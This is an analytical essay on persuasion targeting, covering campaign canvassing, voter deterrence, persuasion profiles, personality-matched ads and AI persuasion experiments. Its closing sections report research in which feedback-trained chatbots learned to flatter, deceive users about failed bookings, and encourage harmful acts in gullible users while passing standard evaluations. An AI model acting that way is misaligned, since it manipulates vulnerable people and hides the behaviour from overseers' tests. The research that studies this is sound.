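A campaign can lose votes by guessing wrongly who is persuadable. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, analysed an experiment by a liberal organization in Wisconsin in October 2008. The organization used a model of voting preferences to select 56,000 people it considered persuadable, each of whom was the only registered voter at their address. It randomly assigned half to a visit from a canvasser supporting Obama.

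Their support scores averaged 48 out of 100. A score of 50 means that about half of similar people support the candidate, not necessarily that each person is undecided. A group of 100 people with that score could all be undecided, or it could contain 50 committed supporters and 50 committed opponents whom the model can't tell apart. In the survey that followed, 58% of the respondents supported Obama, 26% supported his opponent John McCain, and only 16% were unsure.

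The visits seem to have reduced support for Obama. Bailey and colleagues estimated a loss of 1.6 to 1.9 points, depending on how they handled people who didn't answer the survey. Among the roughly 30,000 people who had voted in no more than two of the previous nine elections, one method gives a loss of 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 5.2. These estimates cover everyone assigned a visit, although canvassers spoke to only about a fifth of them.

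Missing answers make these results uncertain. The organization interviewed only 12,442 people, and being assigned a visit made people who had never voted before 3.9 percentage points less likely to answer the survey. Bailey and colleagues therefore had to estimate what the missing people would have said, for example from their age, neighbourhood and voting history. Some of the resulting intervals include zero, but all rule out a gain of more than half a point.

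The drop in survey responses doesn't depend on such assumptions, and suggests some people found the visit unpleasant. Bailey and colleagues quote a Democratic Party chair in Wisconsin who described undecided voters as people "who don't want to hear from you, and are often sick of politics". If that is right, a campaign that assumes undecided voters are persuadable may send its canvassers to many of the sleeping dogs.

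An experiment can help a campaign avoid voters who would react badly to its message, but the resulting targeting rule may be troubling in other ways. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that barred transgender people from using bathrooms matching their gender identity. The flyers argued that the law had cost the state billions of dollars. Kalla and Broockman report that Black voters seemed to react positively and white voters negatively, which the organization had not foreseen. Working America then removed many white voters from its lists, which it could do because North Carolina, unlike many states, records voters' race.

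These white voters lost little by not receiving a flyer they disliked. But if many campaigns follow such rules, people will hear mainly from the side that expects them to respond well, and their race may determine which side that is.

### Targeting people to discourage them from voting

A campaign can also gain by persuading its opponent's supporters not to vote. Let t be the chance that a person votes and p the chance that the vote, if cast, goes to the campaign's candidate and not the opponent. The person's expected contribution to the candidate's lead is

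m = t · (2p − 1)

Small changes in t and p change this contribution by about

Δm ≈ (2p − 1) · Δt + 2t · Δp

For someone with a 60% chance of voting (t) and a 10% chance of choosing the candidate (p), raising p by one percentage point adds 0.012 votes to the candidate's lead, and lowering t by one point adds 0.008. Discouraging this person from voting therefore helps the candidate two thirds as much as persuading her by the same number of points. A campaign that ranks people only by Δm will count a discouraged opponent as a success, even if nobody intended to discourage anyone.

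The best-known allegation of deliberate discouragement concerns Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The British programme Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that it had obtained the campaign's voter database, which put 3.5 million Black Americans in a group labelled "Deterrence". The label is strong evidence that the campaign hoped these people would stay at home, but it does not show which of them saw advertisements meant to discourage them, or whether any stayed at home as a result. Black turnout fell in 2016, but some decline was likely anyway because Obama was no longer on the ballot. The campaign also may not have estimated treatment effects, since ordinary support and turnout scores would have been enough to list likely Democratic voters.

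In a later paper, *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues studied the effect of an $8.9 million online advertising campaign against Trump in 2020. The left-leaning organization Acronym ran the campaign for eight months in five closely contested states. About 1.7 million voters in the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements each, while nearly 290,000 were in the holdout group. Public records show who voted, so the researchers did not need a survey.

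The advertising had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among people leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (P = 0.036), but the fall among Trump leaners has a standard error of 0.3 points and could easily be chance. If the fall was real, it means about 1,500 fewer votes for every 500,000 Trump leaners. At roughly $5 of advertising per person, that is about $1,700 for each vote lost.

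If the same effect applied to 3.5 million people in the "Deterrence" group, about 10,500 fewer of them would vote, spread over several states. This estimate is rough because Acronym wanted to persuade people to vote against Trump, not to keep them at home, and advertisements designed to discourage voting might work better. False information about when or where to vote could also have a much larger effect on the people who believed it.

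Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertising in 2016 changed turnout enough to decide the election. A small effect still matters to anyone who loses a vote because of a lie, and targeting people by race to keep them from voting is wrong even if it fails.

### Whether persuadable voters are easy to manipulate

Voters can be persuadable because they don't know something that matters to them. Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment by Rogers and Nickerson during Oregon's 2008 Senate race. An abortion-rights group surveyed voters, then sent a mailing only to those who supported abortion rights. Many of them didn't realize that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The mailing corrected this belief and changed the vote by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 6.6). These voters had a large treatment effect because they learned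 a fact and used their own judgement to act on it.

Others are persuadable because their opinions conflict. A voter who agrees with one party about taxes and with the other about abortion may change her mind when a campaign draws her attention to one of the two issues. She may be thinking harder about the election than someone who always votes for the same party. But a campaign can also exploit her indecision by exaggerating what is at stake or frightening her shortly before she votes, and her persuasion score would be just as high as if it had only drawn her attention to an issue.

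The Obama campaign's script consisted mostly of one-sided reasons that a listener could still weigh. It included the accusation that Obama's opponents wanted to hand Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to insurance companies and Wall Street banks. If the effect did fade by June, voters may have heard the Republican reply and changed their minds again, or just forgotten the call. Neither would show that the volunteers manipulated anyone.

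Acronym's choice of audience is more worrying. It selected people with middling support and turnout scores, and in July 2020 it also began requiring that they be in the lower half for either estimated attention to politics or estimated likelihood of having a college degree. These people may have the most to learn from an accurate advertisement, and may also be the least likely to recognize a misleading one. Choosing them does not make the advertisements manipulative, but it does raise the risk that errors or distortions go unnoticed.

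A campaign could learn more about why people respond by asking about more than their vote. In Oregon, the researchers measured voters' beliefs about the senator as well as their voting intentions, which showed that the mailing had informed people. A campaign could also present the opponent's reply and check whether the voters it had persuaded kept their new preference. The Obama campaign's first survey asked about voting, opinions of the president and memory of recent campaign contact. Those answers could help identify voters who had changed their minds, but not whether they had found the argument convincing or had given in to pressure.

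## Choosing what to say to each person

Once a campaign or company has decided to contact someone, it still has to choose a message. Tailoring by treatment effect means choosing, for each person, the message with the largest estimated effect. Let Y(m) be what a person does after receiving message m, with Y(0), as before, the outcome without any message. Each message then has its own CATE,

τₘ(x) = E[Y(m) − Y(0) | X = x]

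and the sender picks the m for which this is largest. Y(0) is the same whichever message the sender is considering, so it drops out of the comparison. If chance decided who got which message, the sender only has to see which one led to the most purchases, or the most support, among people of type x. A separate response model for each message is therefore enough for choosing what to say, although it isn't enough for choosing whom to contact.

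Tailoring beats sending everyone the best single message only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose an invented campaign has two messages and equal numbers of younger and older voters, and knows how many percentage points each message adds to its support:

| | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Best message for each group | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

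Tailoring gains half a point over sending everyone message B. If B raised support among younger voters by five points instead of three, it would be the best message for both groups and tailoring would add nothing.

### Persuasion profiles

The researchers Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles developed an early version of this idea, which they called a "persuasion profile". It is a record of which kinds of appeal work on a particular person. They took the kinds of appeal from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose list includes authority (experts recommend it), consensus (other people do it) and scarcity (it is running out).

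In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012), Kaptein and Eckles exposed each participant to persuasive appeals many times, which let them estimate the average effect on each person, provided that earlier messages don't change the response to later ones. Appeals that worked on average had negative estimated effects for many participants. Some of those negative estimates must be noise, but the differences between people persisted over three weekly sessions, so passing moods don't explain them. Personality questionnaires accounted for only a small part of the variation, so a company would learn more by testing appeals on its customers than by asking about their personalities.

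Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, explain how to build a profile from few observations. Suppose a person has received n authority messages and acted after k of them, and that such messages succeed with other people at a rate μ. The estimate for this person is

(k + Mμ) / (n + M)

where M sets how much weight the other people's results get. If μ is 70%, M is 10 and the person has acted after three of ten messages, the estimate is 50%. After 30 successes in 100 messages it would be about 34%, because the person's own record now counts for more. To choose the next message, the system draws a random value from the range of plausible success rates for each appeal and sends the appeal with the highest draw. It therefore keeps trying appeals it is unsure about.

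They tested the system on 1,129 users of a commercial activity monitor, who got a reminder email after three days without uploading their data and another after six. A reminder counted as successful if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

| Reminder | Success rate | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reminder with no appeal | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority appeal, the favourite in a pretest | 24.2% | 26.0% |
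| Appeal chosen at random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Appeal chosen from the user's profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate. Kaptein and van Halteren base their case for the profiles on a statistical model of how quickly the reminders became less effective. Success declined more slowly with profiles than with the plain reminder (P = 0.017) or the authority appeal (P = 0.006), but not significantly more slowly than with random appeals (P = 0.13). The differences in dropout could also be due to chance (P = 0.15). Each user got only about nine reminders, roughly two of each type, so the system had little opportunity to learn anyone's profile.

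A persuasion profile comes closer than an uplift score to measuring susceptibility. Kaptein and van Halteren describe the appeals as cues that let people decide without weighing the merits, which is often sensible, since a product that is nearly sold out may well be good. But the profile records which cue a person relies on, whatever the message promotes. A company could learn from exercise reminders that someone defers to experts, then use an expert to sell the same person a bad loan.

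### Ads matched to personality

Matz and colleagues tailored messages to personality on a much larger scale in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had "liked" pages associated with a trait. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, they showed ads written for extraverts and ads written for introverts to audiences of both types. Across three campaigns that reached 3.5 million people, ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than ads that did not. But the beauty campaign's three million viewers made only 390 purchases, so the result for sales is based on few people.

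Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design could not establish that the matching caused the difference. Facebook's delivery algorithm determines which members of an audience see each ad, and *The A-B Test Deception* describes how this gives every ad its own mix of viewers. Suppose frequent shoppers click on either of two equally good ads 3% of the time, and everyone else 1% of the time. If frequent shoppers make up half of the first ad's viewers and one fifth of the second's, the click rates will be 2.0% and 1.4%, and the first ad will seem over 40% better.

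In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that delivery could distort such studies but thought it unlikely to explain their results. Their doubt is reasonable, because for delivery alone to make matched ads do better in both audiences, the algorithm would have to find better prospects for the extravert ad among extraverts and for the introvert ad among introverts. That is less likely than finding better prospects for the same ad in both audiences, but ruling it out requires knowing who saw which ad.

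Later experiments avoided the problem by controlling who saw each ad, though they measured opinions of ads more than behaviour. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write iPhone ads for different personalities. Participants one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay $33 more for the phone after seeing the ad written for extraverts. The equivalent figure for openness to experience was $19, which could be due to chance (P = 0.085). *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their openness, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that matched ads kept their advantage even when people were warned about the targeting.

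Matching may still matter less than writing a good ad. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between ads written by people and ads written by a language model, both tailored to particular personalities. They chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. In a second study, the ads used general appeals such as authority and consensus, and 800 people chose the model's ads 59.1% of the time.

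### Testing many messages on voters

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from tailoring more directly in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They first ran an experiment to estimate how each message in a set affected different types of people. In a second experiment, they gave some participants the message predicted to work best for their type, some the message that had worked best overall, and others a random message.

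When all the messages promoted the same policy, tailoring was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. Most of this advantage came from one of the two policies, an immigration bill, and tailoring made little difference for the other, a universal basic income. Matching messages to several characteristics worked no better than matching them to one.

Noise is a likely reason for that last result. With ten messages and one yes-or-no characteristic, a campaign has to estimate 20 effects. With three characteristics it has to estimate 80, each from a quarter as many people, which doubles the standard errors. It then picks the message with the highest estimate in each group, which is often the estimate most inflated by chance. Unless the extra characteristics predict large differences in response, these errors cancel the benefit of matching messages to smaller groups. A campaign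 that knows only a voter's party may therefore lose little by not knowing the voter's personality.

For many campaigns, finding one good message may be more valuable than choosing a different one for each person. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Some ads worked meaningfully better than others, but common theories of persuasion did a poor job of predicting which ones would, so campaigns had to test them. Campaigns with enough money to show the winning ad widely gained the most from testing.

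### Whether personal data make AI more persuasive

Language models can write a new message for every person, so several research groups have tested whether giving the models personal data makes them more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold short, structured debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who lacked it (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human opponent.

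Other experiments found much less benefit from tailoring messages to each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested GPT-4's political messages on 8,587 people. Messages that used the reader's personal data moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for messages that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.226). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages persuaded people, but not much more than a single generic message did.

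Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, and personalized the conversations in three ways: by telling the model what the participant thought and why, by training the model on conversations that included such details, and by using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

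These results conflict less than they seem to. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the benefit of the personal data with any advantage GPT-4 had without them. GPT-4 clearly beat people when it had the data and did not clearly beat them when it lacked the data, but this is only weak evidence that the two versions differed. The P-value that Hackenburg and Margetts report implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so their interval runs from about −3.6 to +0.8 and includes a gain of 0.43. The debate experiment was small, and with 900 people it would, other things equal, be about three times less precise. It could not detect a gain of half a point, and if the true gain were that small, any statistically significant gain it found would be a large overestimate.

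The studies also differed in format. Hackenburg and Margetts tested single written messages, while Salvi and colleagues tested debates, in which knowing the opponent might help more. But the largest test also used conversations and found only a small gain, perhaps because a chatbot can tailor its argument without a profile. When someone says that she opposes a tax because her shop barely breaks even, the chatbot can answer that objection, and knowing her age and party in advance then adds little. A long list of arguments has a similar advantage, because it is more likely to include one that appeals to her.

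The evidence suggests that tailoring messages with the kinds of personal data researchers have tried makes them slightly more persuasive on average. The gain may be larger on issues where groups respond to different arguments. There is less evidence about data that reveal a person's weaknesses, such as records of debts or late-night gambling. These might help a manipulative message more than age and party help a political argument.

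### AI against campaign ads and human experts

Conversational AI has become very persuasive, even without much benefit from personal data. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with political advertising. In an August 2025 experiment, a conversation with one of four models raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by 13.6 points and an ad moved it by an estimated 5.9, though the ad's figure came from an earlier experiment. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, both in the August experiment and in a second one that November, which included newer models.

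The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison shows what a campaign could gain if people agreed to talk to its chatbot, which is harder to arrange than showing them an ad. Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to focus on information did not always help, and that it reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

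Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave people a better chance to compete. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and about 13 for AI. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

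The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. It then made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups of people and versions of AI tested, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, but the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the speaker had made things up.

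On this evidence, AI changes people's minds mostly by offering reasons, which looks like persuasion rather than manipulation. But someone given 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check them, and may give in because there are so many. That would exploit a limit on judgement that nearly everyone shares, without any need to single out gullible people.

The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

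### Persuasion during ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

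On one survey question treated as a vote, the eight-week covert treatment moved opinion by one percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36. The covert effect on the index was barely statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test.

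The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The rarity of mentions explains only part of the gap. Among people who encountered the covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

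Participants who used the covert chatbot partly noticed what it was doing. They rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch. The experiment tested only one policy, and it steered the chatbot with instructions alone, so a chatbot trained specifically for covert persuasion might do better. It also provides little evidence about commercial persuasion, where someone who asks a chatbot which phone to buy has already given it a chance to recommend one.

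### Which people AI moves most

How far people can be persuaded depends heavily on their prior opinion. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Part of this gap arises because someone whose agreement starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

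In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 subgroups defined by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. Of the 14 characteristics used to define the subgroups, only prior opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly changed AI's lead. AI led by 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and by 5.4 points among those at the 75th. As with the less attentive voters whom Acronym targeted, the figures don't show whether less informed people learned more or just failed to notice more errors.

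The covert chatbot had a somewhat larger effect on people who had trusted it beforehand, at 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but Velez and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance. The effect was also no larger among people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasive mentions, although these people received more than twice as many.

The best targets also depend on what the sender wants. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, conversations raised signing by 19.7 points. The effects on opinion were mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effects on behaviour were mostly among existing supporters. The instructions that changed opinions most were also different from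 those that produced the most signatures. Telling models to concentrate on information about the issue did well at changing opinions but worst at getting signatures. If a campaign wanted people to act, training its targeting system on opinion surveys could therefore lead it to choose the wrong people and the wrong messages.

### What language models add to targeting by effect

Writing used to limit how many messages a sender could try. A language model can write thousands, but the sender still has to measure their effects. Suppose the true effects of possible messages have a standard deviation of half a point, about 10% of people buy, and a company has 100,000 people for a test. It divides them equally among the messages and keeps the one with the most purchases:

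| Messages tested | People per message | Expected true gain over an average message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.66 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.58 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.27 points |

The best of 1,000 messages is better than the best of ten, but the company is unlikely to find it, because luck mostly determines which message does best in testing. Tailoring makes this harder, since the company has to find the best message for each type of person.

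A reward model, which scores possible replies, can help choose what to say by learning what effective messages have in common. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score, so it tailored each reply by estimated effect. Training on user approval is different because a chatbot can gain approval without changing anyone's mind.

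The method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models that had only basic conversational training. A small model that could run on a laptop went from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. Among the open models, the share of accurate claims also fell by 2.2 points. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so falsehood doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. But a system that selects replies only for their persuasive effect does not filter out errors.

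Language models can also infer characteristics that people haven't disclosed. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* links personality to the text people choose to read, and cites earlier work in which 300 Facebook "likes" predicted a person's personality better than a spouse could. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues found that GPT-4 could guess facts such as a writer's location, income and sex from Reddit comments with about 85% accuracy. Chatbots that remember their users have even more information to draw on. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people, found that personalized models changed how people sought advice and shared information, so personalization may affect how much a system learns about its users as well as how it uses that information.

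The data can also come from the body. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot heart-rate and pupil measurements from a virtual-reality headset. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it had the measurements and 26% when it didn't. The study had only 24 participants. The chatbot was also instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone whenever it had the measurements, so the measurements alone may not explain the whole difference. Still, a system that responds to signs of stress could learn when someone is least able to think clearly, as well as which argument to use.

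Finally, a sender can use a language model to simulate the audience's responses. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate American participants in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. Accuracy was broadly similar for men and women, Black and white participants, and Democrats and Republicans.

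Testing messages on simulated people would be an inexpensive way to discard weak ones before a real test, but this doesn't establish that simulated people can replace real ones for tailoring. Bisbee and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that ChatGPT's simulated answers varied less than real people's. Meguellati and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which models were good at writing persuasive text but notably weaker at simulating how persuasion works.

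Predicting effects well within each group is also easier than predicting how groups differ. If most messages have similar effects on men and women, a simulation that leaves out sex will be accurate for both. In the invented campaign at the start of this section, a simulation could correctly predict the average effects of messages A and B (three and four points) but predict the same effects for voters of every age. A campaign relying on it would send message B to everyone, including the younger voters who respond better to A. To discover the mistake, the campaign would have to test both messages on real voters of different ages.

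## Systems that learn to exploit susceptible users from feedback

A company that targets people by treatment effect normally runs an experiment, estimates the effects and then chooses whom to contact. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can do the same kind of targeting without any of these steps. Its developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of replies that users rated highly. If different people rate different replies highly, the model can learn to treat them differently.

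A contextual bandit is the simplest algorithm that learns like this. It takes in data about a person, chooses an action, records the reward (such as a click or a thumbs up) and gradually shifts towards the actions that get the most reward from similar people. Reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions, so it can also account for later rewards.

### Effects that nobody estimates

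Let r(x, a) be the average reward from taking action a with people of type x. The learner looks for the action with the largest r(x, a). As in the choice between messages, subtracting the reward from some standard action a₀ doesn't change which action comes out on top:

argmaxₐ r(x, a) = argmaxₐ [r(x, a) − r(x, a₀)]

The quantity in brackets is the treatment effect of action a, relative to a₀, on the reward. The learner therefore chooses as if it had compared treatment effects, even if it only predicts rewards. While learning, it tries different actions on similar people, and this partly random variation serves the same purpose as random assignment in an experiment.

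Suppose a chatbot can give either candid or flattering replies, and users rate each reply from 1 to 10. A user is gameable if a system can get good feedback from them by harmful means.

| Type of user | Share of users | Rating for candour | Rating for flattery | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable | 2% | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Other | 98% | 7 | 4 | −3 |

Flattering everyone would lower the average rating by 2.84 points. Flattering only the gameable users would raise it by 0.10, so the best-rated chatbot would flatter only them. The invented casino had only 500 bonuses to give out, but a chatbot can flatter any number of people, so it would flatter everyone whose rating would rise as a result.

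Developers usually also penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this arrangement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a parameter β that sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If there are only two possible replies, the best policy satisfies

log-odds of flattery after training = log-odds before training + β · τ(x)

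where τ(x) is the effect of flattery on the rating. If the original model flattered 1% of the time and β is 1, the trained model will flatter gameable users 60% of the time and other users 0.05% of the time. With β at 2, it will flatter gameable users more than 99% of the time and other users even less often than before.

This assumes that the model can tell the two types apart. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, given the model's input, flattery changes the expected rating by 5p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 37.5%. A model with no information about its users except that 2% are gameable will be candid with everyone. If a conversation contains enough evidence to raise p above 37.5%, the model will flatter that user.

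### Recommender systems that change their users

Reinforcement learning systems can also raise their rewards by changing what people like. For example, a reader might click on 50% of moderate political posts and 40% of partisan ones, but on 70% of partisan posts after seeing one. A system that maximises only the next click would show this reader a moderate post. Over ten posts, though, showing only moderate ones produces an average of 5.0 clicks, while showing only partisan ones produces 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. The first partisan post slightly reduces expected clicks, but the increase in clicks on later posts more than makes up for it.

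Krueger and colleagues described this kind of incentive in 2020 under the name "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a system changes the population it gets its data from. Whether their simulated recommender exploited such changes depended on its learning algorithm. Even a learner designed to maximize only immediate rewards could exploit them when an outer process kept its best-performing versions. Evans and Kasirzadeh later simulated a recommender of political media trained by reinforcement learning. It learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, which made their responses to later ones more predictable.

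In both simulations, the researchers decided in advance how users would react, so the results show what an algorithm can learn if people change that way. Neither was designed to test whether a system singles out vulnerable people.

### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a system learns to exploit susceptible users from feedback. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only examples of good and bad replies. Other common methods need pairs of replies to the same message, which a thumbs-up button doesn't provide.

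In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations served as the thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as the thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these examples and began another round, continuing until the ratings stopped rising. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

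| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
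| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

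At this stage every simulated user gave gameable feedback. That is plausible for the booking assistant, because customers cannot see that the tool has failed. It is much less plausible for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Gameable users had profiles implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles implied that they made their own decisions. In the simulated ratings, only gameable users rewarded harmful encouragement.

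Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It treated two users differently in this way even though their situations were nearly identical apart from their character traits. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the share of gameable users fell.

The way they chose training examples may have helped. If they ranked conversations with all users together and kept the top sixteenth, or 6.25%, the 2% of users who were gameable could have supplied almost a third of the examples. Real systems may select examples differently, but any method that learns mainly from the most enthusiastic feedback will give extra weight to the people who provide it.

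### The cues the model used

Gullible users are easy for the model to identify when their profiles contain the word "gullible", so Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious cues. In these follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable, which made finding them easier than when only 2% were.

In one version, the model saw no profile, only an opening message that made the user's type fairly clear. It learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with profiles. When the opening messages were more ambiguous, it struggled to distinguish users after one turn but did so easily after two. In another version, both types of user started with identical messages, so the model could identify them only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The model misjudged some users who would not have rewarded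 the harmful behaviour, and so behaved harmfully towards them too.

In one test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, with no other systematic difference between their profiles. The model learned to treat the users who liked red harmfully, and it learned this faster than when the profiles described people as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful, so that it took longer to find the harmful replies that got high ratings.

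The cue could indicate the weakness without describing it, like the late-night deposits in the casino example. Removing words such as "lonely" or "addicted" from users' records would therefore offer little protection if other details carried the same information.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. That looks like evidence that the model intended to manipulate people for their own benefit, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent, which matters less on accounts of manipulation that don't require it.

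### Why ordinary evaluations missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In a typical sycophancy question, the user asks for a fact and suggests a wrong answer. Training often did not change the scores, even when every user in training had been gameable. When 2% had been, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

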